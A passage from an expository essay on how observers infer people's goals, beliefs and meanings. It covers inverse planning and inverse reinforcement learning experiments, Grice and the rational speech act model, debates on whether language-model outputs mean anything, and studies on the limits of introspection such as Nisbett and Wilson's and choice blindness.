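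|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning. The difference came from a few films in which the alien's latest step fitted two goals equally well but its earlier path favoured one. People took the earlier path into account, which the rule of thumb can't do. In the third experiment, the rule failed badly because predicting a new route requires some idea of where the alien is trying to go. But no single version of inverse planning did best in all three experiments, so the results support the general approach more than any one account of what people take a goal to be.

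These models also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so observers had to work out only what it wanted, whereas the café problem also requires working out what a person believes.

### The food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added beliefs. In their films, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. In one film, he walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

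People who watched the film concluded that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck never appears, so they could not have reached this conclusion simply by assuming that his goal was whatever he moved towards.

Sixteen people watched a large set of such films and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far space. In the full model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, treats every step as a small disadvantage and chooses by the noisy rule. The researchers chose the β that best fitted people's ratings. They then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. In one reduced version, the student already knows where every truck is, and in another he ignores how far he has to walk. A fourth model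 had no beliefs or desires and predicted the ratings directly from his movements.

In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts were from only the path a man took. They knew that he preferred cart A to B and B to C, that A and B might be closed, and that he would search until he found the best open cart. In one case he looked at the north space, walked on until he could see the west one, and came back to eat at the north. Most people worked out that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. He would have checked the east before settling for the north unless he had already found A, and he would have eaten at A if it had been open.

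| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| He knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The reduced models show that the parts depend on one another. A model that leaves out the effort of walking no longer matches people's judgements about beliefs, even though effort is not itself a belief. If walking took no effort, we could infer nothing from the student's detour about what he hoped to find.

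The weak point is the last figure in the third column, where a model with no representation of minds predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues answer that this model's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and that they had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 48 adjustable weights in the second. That is a fair answer, but the case for the full model rests on its performance across all three kinds of judgement, and the evidence about beliefs alone is thin. The match on desires is also coarser than 0.91 suggests. The films fell into seven types, and once the researchers controlled for type, the full model's finer predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings.

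They had also made 78 films for the first experiment but analysed only 73, because the student's behaviour in the other five was not consistent with rational choice. The results are therefore about how people interpret behaviour that makes sense. They show how well the model agreed with observers, not whether the observers were right, since the student was a triangle on a screen with no real preferences. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan walks to food efficiently, so observers who assume efficiency are usually right about them, but that observers make the same assumption about choices that people make badly.

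### Shortcuts and habits

The café calculation has four rows, but an observer who allowed for every goal a person might have would need far more. Later work suggests that people don't go through them all. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and tried to guess the word. It also describes a model that uses the letters stacked so far to generate a few candidate words, then tests only those by inverse planning. The model predicted people's guesses better than an exact calculation over hundreds of words did, and it was about as accurate at identifying the word with a fraction of the computation. It also explained why people guess wrong when the early letters point to another word, since they may never consider the right one.

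Vision may supply some of the shortcuts. *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition* notes that inverse planning had until then best matched people's judgements of social scenes, but that its calculations are often unmanageable in real scenes. A later brain study, *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, compared an inverse-planning model with a visual model that classifies interactions from the positions, speeds and contacts of the figures. The researchers expected the visual model to match activity in regions that handle social perception, and inverse planning to match activity in regions involved in thinking about minds, but each model helped to explain activity in both. This counts against a neat division between seeing what people are doing and reasoning about why, though it doesn't establish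 that either set of regions carries out the modelled calculations.

Habit is a more serious problem for an interpreter, because it can make the answer wrong. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, point out that people often do things without planning them, because the same actions were rewarded in the past. If the woman worked next door to the far café until last month, she may have gone there without considering the near one. The table has no row for this. An observer who considers only plans will divide all the probability among the four explanations he has, and all four may be false.

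### Why actions alone cannot settle the matter

Computer scientists face the same problem, which they call inverse reinforcement learning, when they want a machine to learn what people want by watching them. The machine is given a policy, meaning what a person does in each situation, and tries to infer a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A machine that had the reward function could help someone in situations it had not been shown, or do a job better than the person it learned from. Some systems also infer beliefs. *AutoToM* (2025) describes one that automatically selects the mental states a question depends on and then applies inverse planning, again assuming that the agent acts rationally.

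The noisy-choice rule predicts the same choices when the signs of β and all the values are reversed, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two cases. For the woman who prefers the near café and thinks it is open, the near café is worth 2 and the far one 0.5. With β at 2, the exponents in the formula are 4 and 1. If the near café is instead worth −2, the far one −0.5, and β is −2, the exponents are still 4 and 1, so she has the same 0.047 chance of walking to the far café.

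In the second description, she dislikes both cafés, dislikes the near one more, and reliably chooses what she likes least. This description is absurd, but it gives the right probability for every choice she makes. Other changes that leave her behaviour the same are harmless. For example, tripling all the values and dividing β by three only changes the units, and she still prefers the same things in the same order.

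Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general the problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if he knew what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit if he could choose any planner, because he could choose one that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour.

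The usual remedy for too many theories is Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Three absurd accounts turn out to be about as short as any account can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
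- In every situation she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks what she wants most.
- In every situation she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks what she wants least.

Each of these accounts can be written as a program for her behaviour plus a line or two. No account can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward function has to reproduce her behaviour.

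A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to separate what she wants from her mistakes. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe fully what someone wants, we would have to say how much of each price was due to bias. Views about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures, and even one person's views can change from day to day. This part of the argument is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

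The reversed account doesn't depend on the conjecture. Putting two minus signs in front of the sensible account, whatever it is, produces its mirror image and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single symbol. But in any language that can express a minus sign briefly, we can't use simplicity to choose between the two. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't help either.

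Dennett's test for real patterns also relies on short descriptions, so it can't show that the woman likes coffee. The explanation that she hates coffee and always chooses badly is as short as the sensible one.

This indeterminacy can do harm, unlike the kind Davidson compared to two temperature scales. The two accounts are equivalent for predicting where she will go, but a friend who wants to do her a favour would buy her a coffee on one account and keep her away from both cafés on the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that quantifies the risk. If a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever he does, there is some reward function under which it is at least half as bad as the worst thing he could have done.

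### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer lacks "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they plan that he can't get from observation alone. They compare this with Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

The café calculation relied on several such assumptions. Requiring β to be positive assumes that the woman tends to choose what she values more, which rules out the mirror image. Fixing β at 2 sets the scale. Her values are allowed to depend only on which café she prefers, whether it is open and how far away it is, which rules out the account on which she wants to do whatever she does. The priors of 0.7 and 0.8 make some of the remaining explanations more probable than others, and they came partly from assumptions about what people usually like and notice. Davidson's charity and Lewis's requirement that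 Karl have good reasons for what he does are assumptions of the same kind.

People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody wants and when she has made a mistake. So the theorem is no reason to doubt that the woman likes coffee. It does refute the idea that a machine could start with only a preference for simple theories and discover what people want by watching them long enough.

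Looking inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, but she calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call is rational either way. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that estimate was high or low.

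This only works if the part of the program labelled as an estimate of winning really is one. If Alice were human, we would have to find the corresponding part of her brain without labels. It would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knew what Bob held, but then we would again be assuming that she usually acts on what she wants.

### When the model of rationality is wrong

Assumptions about rationality can rule out absurd accounts and still be false in ways that matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the three standard models. One assumes that people always choose what is best for them, and another uses the noisy-choice rule. The third, causal entropy maximisation, roughly assumes that people pursue reward while otherwise behaving as randomly as they can. None is true of people, so Skalse and Abate derived mathematically how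 far behaviour can depart from each model before an observer draws false conclusions about the reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very slight error in the assumed model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose the near café is worth 1.5 more to the woman than the other option, she knows that it is open, and she goes there on 19 working days out of 20. An observer who assumes that she never makes mistakes can explain the one exception only by supposing that the two options are worth the same to her. An observer who uses the noisy rule with β at 2 would estimate the difference as log(19)/2, or 1.47, which is nearly right. If he wrongly set β at 1, he would get 2.94.

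The noisy rule also has a weakness: it treats every mistake as an independent accident. Suppose she knows that the near café is open and prefers it, but goes to the far one out of habit. After one walk, the colleague puts the probability that she prefers the far café at 0.87. After a second, he puts it at 0.99, because two independent accidents would be very unlikely. He becomes more confident in this false conclusion each time she follows the habit. Owain Evans and colleagues have dealt with some errors of this kind by building particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferring the bias and the preferences together, but this only works for biases that somebody has thought of.

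Better psychology would make the models more accurate, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. The mathematical results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real people. An interpreter can still test how much a conclusion depends on an assumption by changing the assumption and repeating the calculation. The figure of 0.87, for example, was calculated on the assumption that the walk was a nuisance. If the woman enjoys the walk, so that going to the far café adds 0.5 instead of subtracting 0.5, the probability that she prefers the coffee there falls to 0.60.

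## Inferring what a speaker means

Speaking is an action too, so the colleague can interpret a remark much as he interpreted the woman's walk. Suppose he asks her what the corner café is like and she answers, "The chairs are comfortable." The sentence is only about chairs, but he concludes that she doesn't think much of the coffee. To draw that conclusion, he has to work out why she chose those words over others.

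### Intentions for the hearer to recognise

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what the colleague is looking for. In 1957 he distinguished two senses of "mean". Smoke means fire whether or not anybody intends it to, and Grice called this natural meaning. But when a person means something by a remark, she has an intention of a special kind. On Grice's account, the woman means that the coffee is poor if she intends:

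1. her colleague to believe that the coffee is poor,
2. him to recognise that she intends this, and
3. his recognition to be part of his reason for believing it.

Grice used examples to show why he needed all three conditions. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to believe that the other man did it. He doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because his plan works only if the detective fails to recognise his intention. Suppose, instead, that a woman shows a husband a photograph of his wife embracing another man. She may be open about what she wants him to believe, but the photograph would have convinced him even if he had found it on the floor. If she draws the embrace instead, he has no reason to believe it happened unless he sees that she is trying to tell him something. So she means something by the drawing in a way she doesn't by the photograph.

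A speaker can't mean whatever she likes, because she can't seriously intend a hearer to recognise something he has no way of working out. The woman couldn't use her remark about the chairs to mean that her train was late.

### The cooperative principle

In lectures he gave in 1967, Grice explained how hearers work such things out. People who are talking normally expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

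- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

The remark about the chairs seems to break the maxim of quantity, since someone who asks about a café usually wants to know about the coffee. The colleague can still see the woman as cooperative if he supposes that she has nothing good to say about the coffee and expects him to realise this. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way beyond the literal meaning of her words.

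Hearers draw some implicatures so quickly that the reasoning is easy to miss. Suppose a host comes out of the kitchen and asks a friend by the front door whether everyone is still there. She answers, "Some of the guests left." He can reason as follows:

1. Her sentence is true if some of the guests left, and it would still be true if all of them had.
2. "All of the guests left" would have told him more in the same number of words, and the difference matters to him.
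3. If she knew that all of them had left, she would be breaking the maxim of quantity by saying only "some".
4. He has no reason to think that she is being uncooperative, so she doesn't know that all of them left.
5. She has stood by the door all evening, so she would know if they had.
6. She therefore believes that not all of them left.
7. She can expect him to work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so she means that not all of them left.

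The friend could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself, which shows that "not all" isn't part of what her sentence literally means. The fifth step depends on what she has seen. If she had only noticed some coats missing from the hall, the host would have to stop at the fourth step.

The second step also needs a defence of which sentence the host compares with her answer. "Some but not all of the guests left" would have given him more information too. If he had compared her answer with that sentence, the same reasoning would have led him to conclude that everybody had left. One reply is that the longer sentence takes more effort and speakers should be brief under the maxim of manner, so the fact that she didn't use it is weaker evidence that it is false.

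### Putting numbers on a choice of words

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation that researchers now call the rational speech act model. Suppose a hearer sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of them in mind and may use only one word for its colour or shape. She says "blue".

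A literal hearer considers only which objects the word fits, so he gives the two blue ones a probability of 0.5 each. A hearer who reasons about her choice also asks what else she could have said. The model assumes that speakers prefer words that fit fewer objects, and makes the chance of using a word proportional to one divided by the number of objects it fits:

P(word | object) = (1 / number of objects the word fits) / sum of the same fraction over all words that fit the object

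| Object | Words that fit it, with the number of objects each fits | Chance that she says "blue" | Literal hearer | Reasoning hearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" (2), "square" (2) | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | "blue" (2), "circle" (1) | (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Green square | "green" (1), "square" (2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hearer then applies Bayes' rule, as the colleague did with the walk. If the three objects were equally likely topics, the probability that the speaker means the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, and the probability for the circle is 0.4. The square is more likely because a speaker who had the circle in mind could have said "circle", which fits only that object.

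The speaker's formula is the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, if a word's value is the logarithm of the probability that a literal hearer would pick the right object. If β were 4, she would choose the clearer word much more reliably, and the square's probability would rise from 0.6 to 0.89. Changing the prior also changes the result. If the circle were so eye-catching that people were twice as likely to talk about it as about the blue square, the square's probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.43, and the hearer should guess the circle.

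The same calculation works for the party. Suppose the host thinks it equally likely that all the guests left or only some did, and the friend can say either "some" or "all". If only some left, she has to say "some". If all left, she says "some" one time in three. Hearing "some" therefore raises the host's probability that only some left from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

### How well the model fits people

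Frank and Goodman tested the model online. They asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. To measure the prior, they told a third group that the speaker had used a word they didn't know, and asked which object she was talking about. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the second group's. The second correlation fell to 0.87 when they excluded cases where the word fitted only one object or ruled an object out.

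These figures are less impressive than they look. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) calculated that reasoning about the speaker could single out an object in only about 17 per cent of the original trials. They ran a larger version with 3,374 people and compared the model with a literal hearer, who divides his guesses among the objects that fit the word according to how noticeable they are. The literal hearer matched people's choices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against the model's 0.87.

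The results for one kind of display show what went wrong. People saw, for example, a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, which have the same structure as the squares and circle. The table compares the hearers' choices with what they could have inferred from the speakers' actual behavior in the experiment, assuming each object was equally likely to be the topic.

| Word | Speakers who used it for the blue boot | Speakers who used it for the other object it fits | Resulting probability of the blue boot | Hearers who chose the blue boot |
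|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 32% | 6% (blue mitt) | 84% | 49% |
| "boot" | 68% | 10% (green boot) | 87% | 46% |

The speakers chose clear words even more consistently than in the model, but the hearers guessed as if this gave them no information. In a second experiment, hearers did favour the blue boot when the word was "blue" (64 per cent), but not when it was "boot" (45 per cent).

Practice as the speaker helps hearers infer what a speaker means. In *Speak before you listen* (2021), Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues had 120 people play both roles over many rounds. Extra rounds as a hearer made no difference. But people who played the speaker first later chose the blue boot more often than chance, whichever word they heard, while those who began as hearers did not reliably do so.

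So the evidence supports the model's account of speakers better than its account of hearers. People can reason as Grice described, but they don't always do so when interpreting a single word from a stranger on a screen. An ordinary conversation gives them more information and more reason to make the effort.

### When the speaker isn't cooperating

A hearer who assumes cooperation will misread a speaker who is deceiving him. If the friend at the door knows that every guest has gone, she can mislead the host by saying "Some of the guests left", even though the sentence is true. If she says "Nobody left", she is lying. The host may then understand exactly what she means and be wrong only in thinking that she believes it. Asking her directly whether everyone has gone is a good way to tell these cases apart, because a speaker who was relying on an implicature then has to tell the truth, lie outright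 or avoid the question.

Jokes and irony also break the maxim of quality, but openly. If the friend looks round an empty room and says "Well, nobody left", she expects the host to see that this is false and that she knows it, whereas a liar needs him not to notice. So an obvious falsehood is usually a reason to look for another meaning before doubting the speaker's honesty. Grice called such open violations flouting, and thought that the speaker was still cooperating at a deeper level. According to Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, the rational speech act model can handle irony, exaggeration and metaphor if the hearer also reasons about the speaker's goals. Somebody who says she waited a million years for a table may want to convey how annoyed she was rather than how long she waited.

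Pressure on a speaker can weaken the evidence her words provide. Suppose the friend fears the host's temper, which cuts the weight she gives to saying "all" to a quarter of its earlier value. If everyone has left, she will now say "some" two-thirds of the time, so her answer raises the probability that not all of them left only to 0.6, compared with 0.75 before. If she would say "some" whatever had happened, he learns nothing from her answer. A hearer should therefore consider whether the speaker could safely have said anything else. An employee who praises a plan while her manager is listening may be sincere, but her praise is weak evidence that she likes it.

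Speakers sometimes follow conventions that their hearers don't share. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use the sentence "There is something in the boot", which is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Conventions about how much to say differ too. In 1976 the anthropologist Elinor Ochs Keenan described a community in Madagascar where people often held back information. Someone who was asked where his mother was might answer that she was either at home or at the market. An English hearer would infer that he didn't know which, but people in that community would not normally draw that inference.

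A hearer shouldn't stop assuming that a speaker is cooperating as soon as her remark seems odd, because an odd remark is often a hint. He has more reason to stop if no sensible hint would explain the remark, if it conflicts with something he can check, or if she stands to gain from being believed. Even then, he has to keep relying on the ordinary meanings of her words to tell what she is lying about.

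### Whether a language model's words mean anything

Suppose a chatbot summarises a witness statement and writes "Some of the guests left." A reader will naturally conclude that not all of them did. Grice's explanation of this inference relies on what the speaker knows and intends. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model intends anything, and even about whether its sentences have a literal meaning.

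Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the words language models produce have no meaning. They say that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions.

They defend the first premise with the example of Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, though her words would be true on her listeners' interpretation. They conclude that her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to connect it with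 the conventions of a particular language. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as Sita has a concept of the animal and that concept explains why she says "bat".

The example shows that intentions can decide between two meanings a word already has, but not that a word with a single established meaning loses it when nobody intends anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing, because the copy preserves what the author meant. So the first premise must allow for inherited meaning, and the question is whether a language model preserves enough of what the writers of its training text meant.

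To support the second premise, they point out that a model is trained only to predict tokens, that tokens often don't correspond to meaningful words, and that the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans. They also claim that a model encodes "bat" identically whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the numbers a token starts with, since later layers adjust them to the surrounding words. By their account, an unconscious intention is an internal representation that explains what somebody says. Researchers could look for such representations in a model, and a description of its training can't rule them out.

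In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how new sentences could inherit their meaning. They imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the name comes from people who used it to refer to Plato and the program has kept the structure of the original sentence. A program that picked single words at random might produce a sentence by accident, but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. Lederman and Mahowald liken language models to the first program, because models produce understandable text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

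Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model isn't responding to meaning, because it would learn the same weights and print the same sentences if English words had quite different meanings but occurred in the same patterns. But a photocopier would also print the same page if the words on it had different meanings, and its copies would still mean whatever the writer had meant. The reply shows that the meaning doesn't come from the machine, which is already part of Lederman and Mahowald's account of inherited meaning.

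Newly invented names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. They also describe a model that draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts.

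Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people's intentions could explain how a model's words refer to things. They argue that the explanation can't be human raters' feedback if the words of models trained without it can also refer. It can't be the user's intentions either, since a randomly generated prompt might produce the same text. Nor is it enough that readers can learn from the text. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word. On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these cases provide some evidence that models have intentions. Interpretationists could attribute intentions to models without requiring consciousness or any particular internal structure.

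Both papers therefore link reference to intentions, but they argue in opposite directions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the premise that models have no intentions. They don't discuss "Marion Starlight", but their position implies that the name refers to nobody. Lederman and Mahowald infer that a model may have intentions, which requires the premise that the name refers to Robespierre. They also need interpretationism, or another theory that allows models to have intentions, to explain how this is possible.

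The example alone is not enough to support that conclusion. A reader can identify Robespierre from phrases such as "Committee of Public Safety", which have inherited their meaning, and treat the new name as a label for whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that most model text is meaningful but that its invented names don't refer.

A model's sentences could mean something even if the model meant nothing by them. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, defends a view like this. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, where the bride was that day, and which town an admirer should visit to see the wedding site. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, each time. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted this pattern without crediting ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding. In another trial, however, it answered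 Paris.

Frankish applies Dennett's intentional stance and attributes many beliefs to the model but only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. The aim of the game is to produce replies that are cooperative by the standard of Grice's maxims. Similarly, a chess computer makes good moves without wanting the pleasure of winning. If Frankish is right, a model that prints "Your hat is on fire" produces a meaningful sentence but isn't warning anybody, and on Grice's account the model means nothing by the sentence.

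Frankish's argument depends on the premise that desires to inform or warn people must come from needs that language models lack, such as the need to survive and to cooperate with others. He also relies on Dennett's rule against attributing richer states than prediction requires. But in a text conversation, a desire to be informative and a desire to play a game that rewards informative replies would usually lead to the same words. Evidence to tell them apart would have to come from what a system does outside the conversation, and Frankish considered only chatbots that produce text.

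A reader can judge whether all the guests left without settling this dispute. The calculation for the party requires only that the model's choice between "some" and "all" depend on what happened. Researchers can measure this by giving the model many witness statements and checking its summaries. Suppose it wrote "some" in 90 of 100 summaries when only some guests had left, and in 2 of 100 when everyone had. Its "some" would then favour "not all" by a likelihood ratio of 45 to 1, whether or not it meant anything by the word.

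## How accurately people report their own choices

Suppose the colleague asks the woman why she walked to the far café, and she says she wanted a cardamom bun. He has no reason to think she is lying, but she may still be mistaken. Perhaps she turned that way because the sun was on that side of the street, never noticed this, and gave the bun as her reason because people who walk ten minutes to a café usually want something it sells. Her answer would then be an interpretation of her own behaviour, one the colleague could have made by watching her from the window.

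People may understand their own choices better than observers do if they can introspect, which means learning about their own mental states by a route that observers lack. Psychologists test introspection by finding out what influenced a person's choice, asking the person what influenced it, and comparing the answer with what they found. These experiments have given very different results.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

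In a consumer survey described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and most looked worried by the question.

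Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident and weren't sure what caused it. They suggested that shoppers may look at the items from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of them.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered several questions, including one that asked them to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected them, but these reports were unreliable too. For some answers, nobody reported an influence. For one answer, the number of people who reported an influence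 was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

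Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people report what caused their judgements or choices, they judge which causes are plausible rather than consulting a memory of the mental process. People base these judgements of plausibility on theories about causes that they mostly share with others in their culture. If the real cause is noticeable and plausible, the report will be correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

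Nisbett and Wilson gave the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies hadn't come. That check relies on knowledge a stranger lacks. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that we have a great deal of private knowledge about our sensations, emotions, evaluations, plans and focus of attention, but they denied that we can observe how one of these leads to another.

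### Readers and observers

If people explain their own judgements by shared theories, a stranger with the same theories should explain those judgements just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file showed that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader made four judgements about the applicant and then said how the facts had influenced each one. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements.

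The researchers calculated the true effect of each fact by comparing readers whose files included it with readers whose files did not. They then correlated the average reports with the true effects and with the observers' average guesses.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
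| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows academic results are supposed to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). For the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the true effects but closely resembled the observers' guesses. Based on this result, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a person's report must be more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation.

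### Objections to the evidence

In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

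The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact about the applicant. With so few points, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.90 could produce an observed correlation of 0.11.

Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and every reader correctly reported how it affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed that coffee makes no difference would match the readers' average but be wrong about every reader.

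*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) makes a different objection to sceptical conclusions from the stocking study. It argues that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper might know that she felt each pair, thought the last one slightly smoother and chose it. She could be wrong about why it felt smoother without being wrong about how she decided.

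This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the study shows that people can't observe themselves deciding. It is weaker against Nisbett and Wilson's narrower claim, which was about reports of causes. Someone who asks a shopper why she chose a pair usually wants to know what made the difference, and no shopper mentioned the one factor the study had shown to matter.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. (Most of their own guesses about what would influence people were wrong too.) They also conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people might report their choices more accurately if researchers coached them in introspection or interrupted them while they were deciding.

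### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them it influenced. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 would have chosen the rightmost pair. Suppose 21 chose it instead. Position would then account for about eight of those choices, but we could not tell which eight. Some of the shoppers who denied that position had affected them may have been right.

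Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving a false explanation for a choice. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and for three of those pairs the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

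Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed brought the figure to at most 26 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because someone who catches one swap starts looking for others. People who could look at the faces for as long as they liked noticed more swaps than people who had two or five seconds, but it made no difference whether the two faces were fairly similar or very different. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

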